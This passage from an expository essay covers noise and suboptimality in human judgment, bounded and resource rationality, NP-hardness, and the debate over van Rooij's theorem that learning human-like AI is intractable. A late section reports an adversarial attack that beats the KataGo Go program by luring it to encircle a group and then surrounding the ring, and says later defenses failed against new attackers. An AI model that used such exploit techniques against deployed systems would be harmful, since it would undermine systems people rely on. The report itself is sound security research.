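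Pathologists were somewhat more consistent in a test where the gap between readings was much shorter. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) describes a worldwide course in which pathologists scored 15 tissue samples for a protein on two successive days. In 4,441 repeat readings, they put 95.9% of samples on the same side of a low cutoff both days, and 91.4% on the same side of a high one. Some may have remembered the previous day's answers.

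Such figures do not limit how well someone else could match the expert. Suppose an examiner gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 95% of the time. Two of the examiner's answers to that question then agree 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the time. A colleague who always gave the usual answer would match the examiner's decisions 95% of the time, more often than the examiner does.

### Errors in combining evidence

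Noise could enter when people take in information, when they work out what it means, or when they respond. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a card game to separate these possibilities. On each trial, participants saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, about three a second, and then said which of two or three decks the patterns had come from. Each deck favoured stripes at a particular angle, but the angles varied so widely that a single pattern was only a weak clue to the deck.

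The best method is Bayesian inference, the mathematically correct way to update probabilities as evidence comes in. In this game, a player using it converts each angle into evidence for or against each deck and adds up the results. People's accuracy rose with the number of patterns but stayed well below what Bayesian inference would achieve.

Carelessness in the final choice would add the same amount of variability after two patterns as after sixteen. In the experiment, variability grew almost in proportion to the number of patterns, so each pattern must have added some error. Poor eyesight might have the same effect, but it would account for the errors in a second experiment only if participants had trouble telling apart angles that differed by 21 degrees. When the researchers asked only about the last pattern, the same people could distinguish angles 2.4 degrees apart.

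Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 89% of the excess variability in their first experiment, and 96% in their second, to inference. Both experiments were small, with 22 and 17 people analyzed.

A third experiment, with 18 people, secretly repeated whole sequences of patterns to separate consistent biases, which would produce the same wrong answer both times, from noise, which would often produce different ones. Biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent patterns and to stripes close to vertical or horizontal, accounted for about a third of the shortfall, and noise accounted for the rest. In the version with two decks, noise alone wasted about 29% of the information in each pattern.

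Participants didn't improve or tire noticeably during the sessions, so Drugowitsch and colleagues concluded that the noise was close to the limit of human precision in this game. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because each experiment lasted two sessions of about an hour at most, and the researchers leave open whether weeks of practice would help.

### A wrong rule can look like noise

In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued that much of the variability in behaviour comes from people consistently applying a faulty method. In their example, a politician pays two companies for a weekly approval poll. One company asks 900 people and the other asks 100. The true approval rating is always 60%.

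The best estimate gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9 and the smaller one 0.1. Its standard deviation from week to week is about 1.5 percentage points, which is unavoidable with 1,000 respondents. A politician who wrongly assumes that the polls are the same size will take the plain average, which has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The politician's method contains no randomness, but it gives the small poll too much weight and so lets through more of its sampling error, which looks like noisier thinking to someone who sees only the politician's estimates.

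The repeated sequences in the card game tested this idea. Given the same two poll results again, the politician would produce the same estimate. Drugowitsch's participants often answered differently when a sequence was repeated, so a fixed faulty rule can explain only about a third of the shortfall in that game.

But repetition can't so easily settle another claim by Beck and colleagues, that a faulty rule can amplify small random fluctuations inside the brain as well as errors in the outside information. They simulated two detectors that judged which way a striped pattern leaned, one tuned to the right stripe width and the other to the wrong one. With the same faint noise in the picture, the output of the badly tuned detector varied 54 times as much. The fluctuations inside a brain differ each time, so a person with such a detector would give inconsistent answers to identical pictures. The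 two-thirds figure is therefore better evidence of how unpredictable people's choices are than of how noisy their neurons are.

The two accounts can both be true. Drugowitsch Lab (2020) later announced work with other laboratories in which mistaken assumptions, not neuronal noise, could produce variable behaviour. Beck and colleagues expected faulty approximations to matter most in complex tasks such as recognizing objects, where no brain could represent all the relevant statistics, but the card game is much simpler.

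### Randomness can help

Some variation in choices may be useful. A person who always goes to their favourite restaurant will never find a better one, so an occasional random choice can pay off, especially for someone who will be in town for a while. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, tested this with two virtual slot machines. After four trial plays, participants had either one or six free choices. With six choices left rather than one, they more often picked the machine that had paid less so far.

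Unknown to the participants, the researchers repeated each set of trial plays later on. If someone picks the lower-paying machine with probability *p*, purely at random, their two choices should differ with probability

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For a *p* of 20%, that is 32%. If a person's choice depends entirely on the payouts they saw, it should never differ. The 65 people in the analysis fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimated that at least 14% of the variability (plausible range 5% to 29%) was a consistent response to details of the payouts, which leaves up to 86% that could be random. The true random share may be lower, because choices might also depend on things the researchers didn't record, such as where a person was looking.

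A much larger analysis, *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used data from 1,392 people to test whether the standard model was too crude to detect a pattern in their choices. Flexible neural networks predicted the choices better overall, but choices were still harder to predict when people had more plays left than when they had only one.

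But not all variation of this kind is exploration. In 2019, Charles Findling, Valentin Wyart and colleagues studied people learning which of two options paid better as the rewards changed. They found that most choices of the apparently worse option came from noise in learning. People updated their estimates imprecisely, then chose the option that had come to seem best. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* suggests that people have some control over the variability of both their learning and their choices. When rewards changed unexpectedly, participants chose more variably but learned more precisely.

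Noise in learning may even have benefits. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, added random errors to the internal calculations of artificial neural networks. With a moderate amount of noise, the networks performed better under kinds of uncertainty they hadn't been trained on. This shows that noise can help a learning system, but not that the human brain is noisy for that reason.

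Sanborn and colleagues go further and argue that noise plays a central part in human intelligence. On their account, the mind uses randomness to move from one possibility to another, usually a similar one, and judges how likely an answer is by how often it comes up, instead of calculating probabilities directly. Such a process would produce errors that drift instead of varying independently, with an occasional large jump, and they find both patterns in people's estimates. Their theory explains the form of the noise better than random slips do, though other processes could produce similar patterns.

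### Finding a route by eye

People do surprisingly well at some problems that are too large to solve by checking every option. The best-studied example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of towns. Ten towns have 181,440 different tours, and 20 have about 6 × 10¹⁶.

In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave people printed puzzles that asked for the shortest tour through 10 or 20 points. People's tours were close to the best known ones, and far better than those of three simple computer methods. In 2006, Matthew Dry and colleagues tested people on puzzles with 10 to 120 points. Across this research, people's tours are typically about 1% longer than the shortest for 10 to 20 points and about 11% longer for 120.

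The time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. A puzzle with 120 points has about 10¹⁹⁶ tours, so participants can't have compared more than a tiny fraction of them. They seem to use the overall shape of the points, for example by starting with a loop around the outer ones. This depends on seeing the points laid out on a page, because a table of distances between towns wouldn't show their shape.

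These results fit satisficing well. People give up a little quality and save an enormous amount of effort, although they give up more quality on larger puzzles. The next section covers the mathematical question of whether such shortcuts avoid the difficulty of the underlying problem.

### Close to optimal in perception

In a few tasks, people come close to the best possible result. The standard example is a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks. Participants judged the height of a ridge by looking at it, feeling it between finger and thumb, or doing both. The researchers could make the image less reliable by adding noise.

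If σ_V and σ_T are the standard deviations of the errors from vision and touch, the best way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by its reliability, 1/σ². The weight for vision is then

*w*_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²)

and the variance of the combined estimate is

σ² = σ_V² × σ_T² / (σ_V² + σ_T²)

If a person's errors have a standard deviation of 3 mm by sight and 4 mm by touch, the formula for minimizing the combined error gives vision a weight of 0.64 and touch 0.36. The combined error is then 2.4 mm, smaller than with either sense alone. Ernst and Banks measured people's errors with each sense separately, used the formula to predict their judgments using both, and found a close match. As the image became noisier, participants relied more on touch, by about as much as the formula predicted.

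This is optimal use of noisy information from the eyes and fingers, and someone with a ruler would still do better. The result also doesn't extend to everything the senses do. *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, a 2018 review by Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison, describes eight classes of failure. For example, people trade speed against accuracy badly, report too much or too little confidence, and weigh evidence wrongly, including in some experiments on combining the senses. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and build models that explain it across many tasks.

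*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* gives a reason to distrust some of the earlier claims of optimality. Researchers often compared a perfect Bayesian model with a cruder rule of thumb and called people optimal if the Bayesian model fitted better. But a person can follow the right method imprecisely, so only a good fit to a Bayesian model with no imprecision would be evidence of optimal behaviour.

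Performance also depends on how complicated the problem is. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, note that people use past experience well when it follows a simple bell curve, but take much longer to learn and appear to do worse when it is lopsided or has two peaks. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, asked people to judge the average angle of several striped patterns at once. They argue that people allow for the noise in their eyesight but not for the noise they add when combining the patterns.

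### Heuristics and biases

Psychologists draw different conclusions about human reasoning from these shortfalls. In *Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that usually help but sometimes lead to large, predictable errors.

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave school pupils five seconds to estimate a product. Some saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and others saw the same numbers in the opposite order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people do the first few steps, use the result as an anchor, and adjust it too little.

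The standard here is logic, arithmetic and probability theory. The order of the numbers can't affect their product, so at least one group must have been wrong, whatever the pupils' circumstances. This makes errors easy to identify. But the approach is less useful for explaining when a short cut will work well, or why people use it rather than another.

### Ecological rationality

Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues judge a shortcut by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a theme from Simon's 1956 paper. They also argue that some famous errors come from how researchers present the problem. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a test detects 80% of cases but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Few people can work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The problem is easier in whole numbers. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and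 8 of them test positive, along with about 95 of the 990 healthy women, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or about 8%. In a 1995 study, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that presenting such problems in whole numbers raised the share of correct reasoning from 16% to 46%.

Their more surprising claim is that a simple rule can predict better than a complicated one. For instance, a rule called "take the best" decides which of two cities is larger by first checking the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is the national capital. If that clue favours one city, the rule picks that city and ignores the remaining clues. Otherwise, it moves on to the next clue.

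Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein used 20 real data sets to compare this rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. They measured how well each method fitted the data it had learned from, and then how well it predicted new cases.

| Method | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 75% | 71% |
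| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |

Regression has more numbers to estimate, so with few examples it fits chance patterns in the data. "Take the best" has more bias, but its predictions vary less from one sample to the next, so its total error can be smaller. The advantage is only three points and depends on small samples and a few very good clues. With plenty of data, regression should do as well. The comparison shows that people could do well with the rule, but not that they use it. In later experiments by Arndt Bröder, many participants used other strategies, and the rule became more popular when looking up clues cost money.

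### Resource rationality

Resource rationality starts from the cost of thinking. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the approach in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). Lecture slides from the Gershman Lab express the idea compactly:

best strategy = the strategy with the highest [expected value − λ × cost of computation]

Here λ is the utility subtracted for each unit of computation. It is higher for someone who is busy or tired. Like bounded optimality, the standard compares a mind only with what it could have achieved with the same resources. In the house example, the best threshold by this standard is $18,000, while Simon's seller is satisfied with $15,000.

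The approach can explain why people seem to think so little before deciding. In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues supposed that people decide by imagining a few possible outcomes, as in the theory of Sanborn and colleagues, and asked how many they should imagine. In one example, a person chooses between two options, and the probability that the first is right is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The person imagines an odd number of outcomes and goes with the majority. Imagining each outcome takes one second, and acting on the decision takes either one second or sixty.

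| Outcomes imagined | Correct decisions | Correct per hour if acting takes 1 second | Correct per hour if acting takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 1,200 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 630 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 429 | 39.6 |

Even with unlimited thought, the person would be right only 75% of the time, because the outcome is uncertain. Imagining a single outcome brings their accuracy most of the way to that level. When decisions are quick, stopping after one is by far the best policy, and a person who does this will look noisy to an observer. This assumes that a mistake wastes only the time spent on the decision. A surgeon deciding whether to operate has good reason to think for longer, because a mistake could harm the patient.

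Resource rationality can also account for anchoring. If each adjustment takes time and brings a smaller improvement than the last, it makes sense to stop before reaching the right answer. The pupils' low estimates could therefore be reasonable, given that they had only five seconds. Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, argue similarly that the distorted way people treat money and probabilities may suit a mind that can't calculate exactly.

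The approaches therefore differ on whether the pupils made a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman compare the estimate with the right answer, Gigerenzer would ask how well the same habit works outside the laboratory, and Lieder and Griffiths ask whether the pupils could have used the five seconds better. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, had already distinguished choosing the right thing from choosing by a sensible process, and a person can do one without the other.

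They also lead to different experiments. If anchoring is a sensible way to save effort, paying people to be accurate should reduce it. Tversky and Kahneman found that it didn't when the anchor was a random number from a wheel of fortune. Joseph Simmons and colleagues later found that payment did help when people knew which direction to adjust in. This favours resource rationality, but only with a condition that the simple version of the theory lacked.

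### Can costs explain anything?

Critics object that researchers can make any behaviour look rational by adjusting how demanding they assume thinking is. They can explain why people think too little by assuming that thinking is very demanding, or why people think too much by assuming that it isn't. The objection has merit because researchers usually can't observe how demanding a thought is and have to infer it from the behaviour they want to explain.

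The kind of cost assigned to thinking affects which answer counts as rational, as does the amount. Suppose someone first thinks a ball came from jar A, with odds of 4 to 1, and then sees evidence that is nine times as likely if it came from jar B. Correct Bayesian reasoning gives odds of 9 to 4 for B, or 69%. Now suppose thinking has a cost, with λ equal to 1. If the cost depends on how far the person's belief moves, the formula in the Gershman Lab's slides raises the strength of the evidence to the power 1/(1 + λ), so 9 becomes 3. The odds for B are then 3 to 4, or 43%, and the person still favours A. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, the cost depends on how precise the final belief is, and the same power applies to the initial odds too, so 4 becomes 2. The odds for B are then 3 to 2, or 60%, and the person favours B. A researcher who could choose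 the kind of cost after seeing the person's answer could call either answer rational.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers should set the costs from independent evidence, such as how long a mental step takes, and then predict behaviour in a new situation. In experiments on anchoring, Lieder and colleagues varied the cost of time and the cost of error separately. People's estimates stayed closer to the anchor when the cost of time was high and moved further from it when the cost of error was high. These results could have contradicted the theory, but they didn't. The jar example can also be turned into a test, because the two kinds of cost predict different choices for the same person.

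A successful prediction may not identify the cause. The second formula makes older evidence fade gradually from memory, but a person who believes the world keeps changing would also discount old evidence, even if thinking took no effort. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* acknowledges that the two explanations can produce the same pattern.

When people don't behave as a resource-rational model predicts, Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising its assumptions about the mind's resources and trying again. This is a sensible way to find out how people think. But a researcher who keeps revising a model until the behaviour counts as rational can't use the result as evidence that people are rational.

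## Does human-level intelligence require exact solutions to hard problems?

People asked for the shortest route through all the towns on a map usually find a good route rather than the shortest, which might suggest that a human-level machine needs only good-enough answers. However, some cognitive scientists argue that good-enough answers can be just as hard to find as exact ones, and that machines can't realistically learn to match people even roughly.

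### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows moderately with its size, for instance as the cube of the number of towns. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a method that needs *n*³ steps for *n* towns takes about half a millisecond for 80 towns. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 18 minutes for 40 towns, 37 years for 60 and 38 million years for 80.

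Many problems are easy to check but seem hard to solve. If someone claims to have a tour shorter than 105 km, anyone can add up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a quick check like this can confirm every correct "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would provide a quick method for everything in NP. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, and so are many problems in scheduling, packing and logic. No one knows whether quick methods for these problems exist, which is the P versus NP question, but most computer scientists expect that they don't.

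NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an NP-hard problem can have many easy examples. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Their method could still take impractically long on another set of points. How hard a problem typically is depends on which examples come up in practice.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability, because its results mainly describe fully general methods as problems grow without limit. This objection is fair for NP-hardness but too broad for the whole field, since encryption works because some problems appear to be hard in nearly every case, including at the sizes people use. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI and other advances already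 provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains unbroken.

A human-level machine has to match people, and people don't reliably find exact solutions to large NP-hard problems, so the machine doesn't have to either. This argument is valid for any definition of AGI that uses a human baseline, whether the baseline is a typical person or the best one.

### Good-enough answers can be hard too

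People may cope with hard problems by settling for approximate answers, which are easier to find for some problems but not all. For example, in the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found tractable methods for planning a tour of towns on a flat map that guarantee a length within 1% of the shortest, or within any other chosen percentage.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the distances can be any numbers. Suppose direct roads connect only some pairs of 20 towns, and someone wants to know whether a round trip on these roads can visit every town exactly once. That question is NP-hard when the number of towns can grow. Now set the distance between two towns to 1 km if a road connects them and 1,000,000 km if not. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour is 20 km. If it doesn't, every tour is longer than 1,000,000 km. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the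 shortest tour would return at most 20,000 km in the first case, so one could tell from its answer whether the round trip exists. Finding even this loose an approximation is therefore NP-hard.

For some problems, it is hard to do better than guessing. One example is satisfying as many conditions as possible on a list for a party, where each condition can be met by any one of three yes-or-no choices, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or don't invite Carl". Deciding by coin toss breaks a condition only when all three choices go the wrong way, which happens one time in eight, so coin tosses satisfy 87.5% of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no tractable method can guarantee noticeably more than 87.5%, even for lists where some set of choices would satisfy every condition.

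Iris van Rooij, Todd Wareham and colleagues have used results like these to criticize theories of the mind. In a 2011 paper, *Bayesian intractability is not an ailment that approximation can cure*, Johan Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij addressed psychological models that describe thinking as Bayesian inference. Exact inference is intractable for many of these models, and psychologists usually replied that the brain only approximates it. The paper pointed to proofs that approximating it is intractable too. People may still think the way the models describe, but calling the inference approximate doesn't explain how they finish it in time.

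Van Rooij, Cory Wright and Wareham made a related argument about heuristics in 2012. If a theory describes people as solving an intractable problem, and then explains that they use a shortcut, the shortcut must often give different answers from the theory, so the theory was wrong about which problem people solve. They recommended revising the description of the problem until it is tractable. For example, a method might need 2ᵏ × *n* steps, where *n* is the number of facts a person knows and *k* is the number that conflict with one another. With 1,000 facts and five conflicts, that is 32,000 steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a method that checks every combination of facts. A theory that applies only when there are few conflicts could then explain how people solve the problem.

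A similar difficulty affects Gerd Gigerenzer's view that people carry a toolbox of shortcuts suited to their environment. Each shortcut may be quick to use, but the right set has to be assembled first, and just 30 candidate shortcuts allow about a billion possible toolboxes. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* finds that assembling the right set is intractable, even under conditions that are enough for a toolbox to work well once it exists. Supposing that the toolbox evolved along with the environment doesn't remove the difficulty.

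These are good reasons not to treat satisficing as a complete explanation of human thinking, but they don't imply that human-level intelligence requires exact solutions. People think with brains of limited size and in limited time, so whatever they do must be tractable under the conditions they meet. If thinking is a form of computation, as is usually assumed, some program could do it too, though it is much less obvious that engineers could find that program.

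### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that finding it by machine learning is intractable. Their argument concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who is trying to build a human-like AI in ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia has free access to perfect records of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and it may be quick to run.

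The records are pairs, each with a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. They come from a probability distribution called 𝒟. Dr Ingenia's task, AI-by-Learning, is to use samples from 𝒟 to find a program *A*, no larger than a given size *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and |*B*| is the number of them.
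- *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*.
- *n* is the maximum length of the description of a situation, in bits.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance.

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a situation drawn at random from 𝒟. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be one of those. If people might show 4 of 64 possible behaviours, the fraction is 6.25%, and a program that gave a human-like response 7% of the time could pass.

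The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but it has to stay above 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d* once *n* is large. Dr Ingenia's learning method doesn't have to succeed every time either. Its probability of success, δ(*n*), only has to stay above a bound of the same form.

This requirement is much weaker than optimal behaviour. A typical human mistake counts as human-like, and the program can behave unlike any person most of the time and still meet it. Pointing out that people are imperfect too therefore does not refute the theorem.

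The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no particular connection with people. A solver can draw samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and is promised that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of at most size *k* predicts *y* from *x* perfectly.
2. No program of that size predicts *y* correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

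The solver has to say which case holds. In the second case, the permitted advantage over a coin toss is tiny; if *n* is 10,000 and *c* is 0.5, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Although the two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable, given standard assumptions similar to P ≠ NP.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could solve this problem too. The steps are as follows:

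1. Suppose that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any example of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human response to it, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run the learning method many times on samples, which produces many candidate programs.
4. Test each candidate on new samples and keep the most accurate.
5. If it is clearly right more than half the time, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

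In the "chance" case, no program of the permitted size can do clearly better than a coin toss, so the final test will almost certainly fail. In the "perfect" case, the learning method should sometimes find a program that does better. If it succeeds in only 1% of runs, the chance that all 500 runs fail is less than 1%. The program's advantage over a coin toss may be as small as 1/*n*. When *n* is 10,000, a few hundred million test samples would detect that advantage, and the number of samples needed grows moderately with *n*.

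All five steps are tractable, so together they would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a reasonable time. Hirahara's result rules that out, so the assumed learning method can't exist, and AI-by-Learning is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only because people test them too gently. They extend the argument to single capacities such as language or reasoning, because each of these alone must handle an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building the mind one part at a time wouldn't help. If engineers could tractably build every part and put them together, they would have a tractable way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

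### Which distribution does the proof cover?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that the problem in the proof is intractable but denies that this problem is learning human behaviour. The original paper informally describes 𝒟 as the distribution of what people do, but its proof allows 𝒟 to be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, and its appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". A method could therefore learn human behaviour and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 2 of the proof wouldn't work.

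Human behaviour has structure that a learning method can use. Chess players follow the rules of chess, sentences follow grammar, and the scenes people see contain objects and surfaces rather than random dots. As Guerzhoy reads it, the theorem shows only that no tractable method can learn every pattern that a small, efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. One source of unlearnable patterns is cryptography, which is designed to scramble its output so that nobody can work out the rule from examples.

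The same proof would rule out things that machines have already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to test image recognition. Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet pictures", so learning to label the pictures should be intractable. But neural networks learned to do it well from 2012 onwards. Either the formal problem doesn't capture what people mean by intractable, or the proof has a flaw, or the networks achieved something intractable.

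Guerzhoy also applies the substitution to a simpler task, separating pictures whose average brightness is above the midpoint from those below it. The theorem's argument would then imply that this task is intractable to learn, which is false, because a program can easily learn it however large the pictures are. This example avoids a possible defence of the theorem, that ImageNet pictures have a limited size whereas intractability concerns how the computation needed grows with the size of the input.

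A problem can be hard in general without every case of it being hard. SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of true-or-false choices satisfies every condition on a list, is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists when each condition involves only two choices. Similarly, the fact that some distributions are hard to learn doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real task is at least as hard as the one in their theorem, because the theorem assumes ideal conditions and real engineers have messier data. Guerzhoy replies that the theorem's task is easier in some ways but harder in another, because it requires a method that works on every distribution. The theorem therefore sets no lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

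### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some feature that makes it hard to learn, and nobody has one. A definition of "human-like" would have to exclude all the distributions that no group of people could produce. The requirement that a computer can easily sample from a distribution excludes very few of them.

One possible repair relies on people's ability to follow instructions. A person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including one that scrambles a message, so records of human behaviour might contain unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy objects that the procedure may be much easier to learn if the records include the person's intermediate steps. If the records leave them out, the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages that someone has encrypted with a secret key. Being unable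 to guess the key isn't a failure of intelligence, and people can't do it either.

A proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no bias suits every problem, but a suitable bias can make a particular problem learnable. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited images. There may or may not be a design that suits human behaviour as a whole. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem doesn't prove human-level AI is unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable.

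The journal that published the theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, has since published the reply. Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026), writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. They cite the 2024 theorem as having established this and don't answer the objection about distributions. They add that psychologists have no tractable theory of any general human ability, such as reasoning or planning, because existing models are either narrow or intractable. This may well be true, but a learning method can produce a working program that nobody has a theory of.

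On the evidence so far, Guerzhoy is right about the main point. The theorem is about learning in general, and the paper doesn't show that it applies to human behaviour. The low bar makes the theorem sound powerful, but it also makes it hard to believe that existing systems fall short. If a situation is a typed question and a behaviour is a reply of 100 characters, nearly all possible replies are gibberish. A random reply then has almost no chance of being one a person might give, so a chatbot beats chance if even a few of its replies are. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that existing systems fall short because they go wrong in exponentially many situations, but the inequality averages over situations drawn from 𝒟, so failures in rare situations hardly affect it. They could still reply that the chatbot's advantage over chance would vanish as situations became longer and more complex, which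 no finite test can rule out but the theorem doesn't prove.

Van Rooij and colleagues also dispute that AGI is inevitable if companies continue on their present course, and this part of their case holds up. A guarantee of success would need a proof that the learning task is tractable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has one.

Guerzhoy (2026) later added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. A physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language. According to Guerzhoy, anyone who thinks that no physical process could tractably do this has to accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP. But as the SAT comparison suggests, neither conclusion is necessary, because the general problem could be intractable while the particular case that arose in evolution was manageable.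 The argument also has limited force against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour.

### Better than every person, but not perfect

Games provide cleaner evidence about exact solutions, because perfect play has a precise meaning. In 1994, the checkers program Chinook became world champion when Marion Tinsley, widely considered the best player in history, withdrew from their match because of illness. Chinook had no exact solution to the game. Its creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and colleagues announced one only in 2007, in *Checkers Is Solved*, which showed that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

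Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but researchers proved that a player can always draw without evaluating them all. They needed only one adequate reply to each of the opponent's moves. They searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions with ten or fewer pieces, for which they had already calculated every result. The project took 18 years, with dozens of computers running for much of that time.

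Chess has more than 10⁴⁴ positions, and nobody has solved it. Computers have calculated perfect play only for positions with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. If the board could be any size, deciding who wins at chess or checkers would provably take exponential time, a stronger result than NP-hardness because it doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Programs still beat every human champion on an ordinary board. Where perfect play hasn't been calculated, they estimate which side is better and search a limited number of moves ahead, as people do.

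A superhuman program can also be much further from perfect play than its record suggests. KataGo, a Go program, is stronger than any professional in normal games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it didn't play Go well in general.

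Its main strategy is simple enough for people to learn. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't recognize the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online, without computer help during play. In a 2024 follow-up study, the researchers tested three ways to defend Go programs. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

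KataGo usually plays at a superhuman level, but its worst games are poor. If "superhuman" strictly means better than every person tested, KataGo no longer qualified once Pelrine beat it. That seems too harsh a judgment of its overall ability, but it is the right one for anyone who plans to rely on the program against a determined opponent. People have weaknesses too, but nobody can play millions of games against a champion to find them. Perfect play would remove such weaknesses, which is a practical reason to want it even though no human-level standard requires it.

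### The Tower of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested AI models on increasingly large versions of four kinds of puzzle. Many readers took the results as proof that AI models can't really reason. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player must move one disk at a time and can't place a disk on a smaller one.

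To move *n* disks, a player first moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the others back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the fewest moves needed,

M(*n*) = 2 × M(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. The solution is long but easy to find, because the same short rule gives every move. The shortest-tour problem has a short answer, but finding it may take an enormous search.

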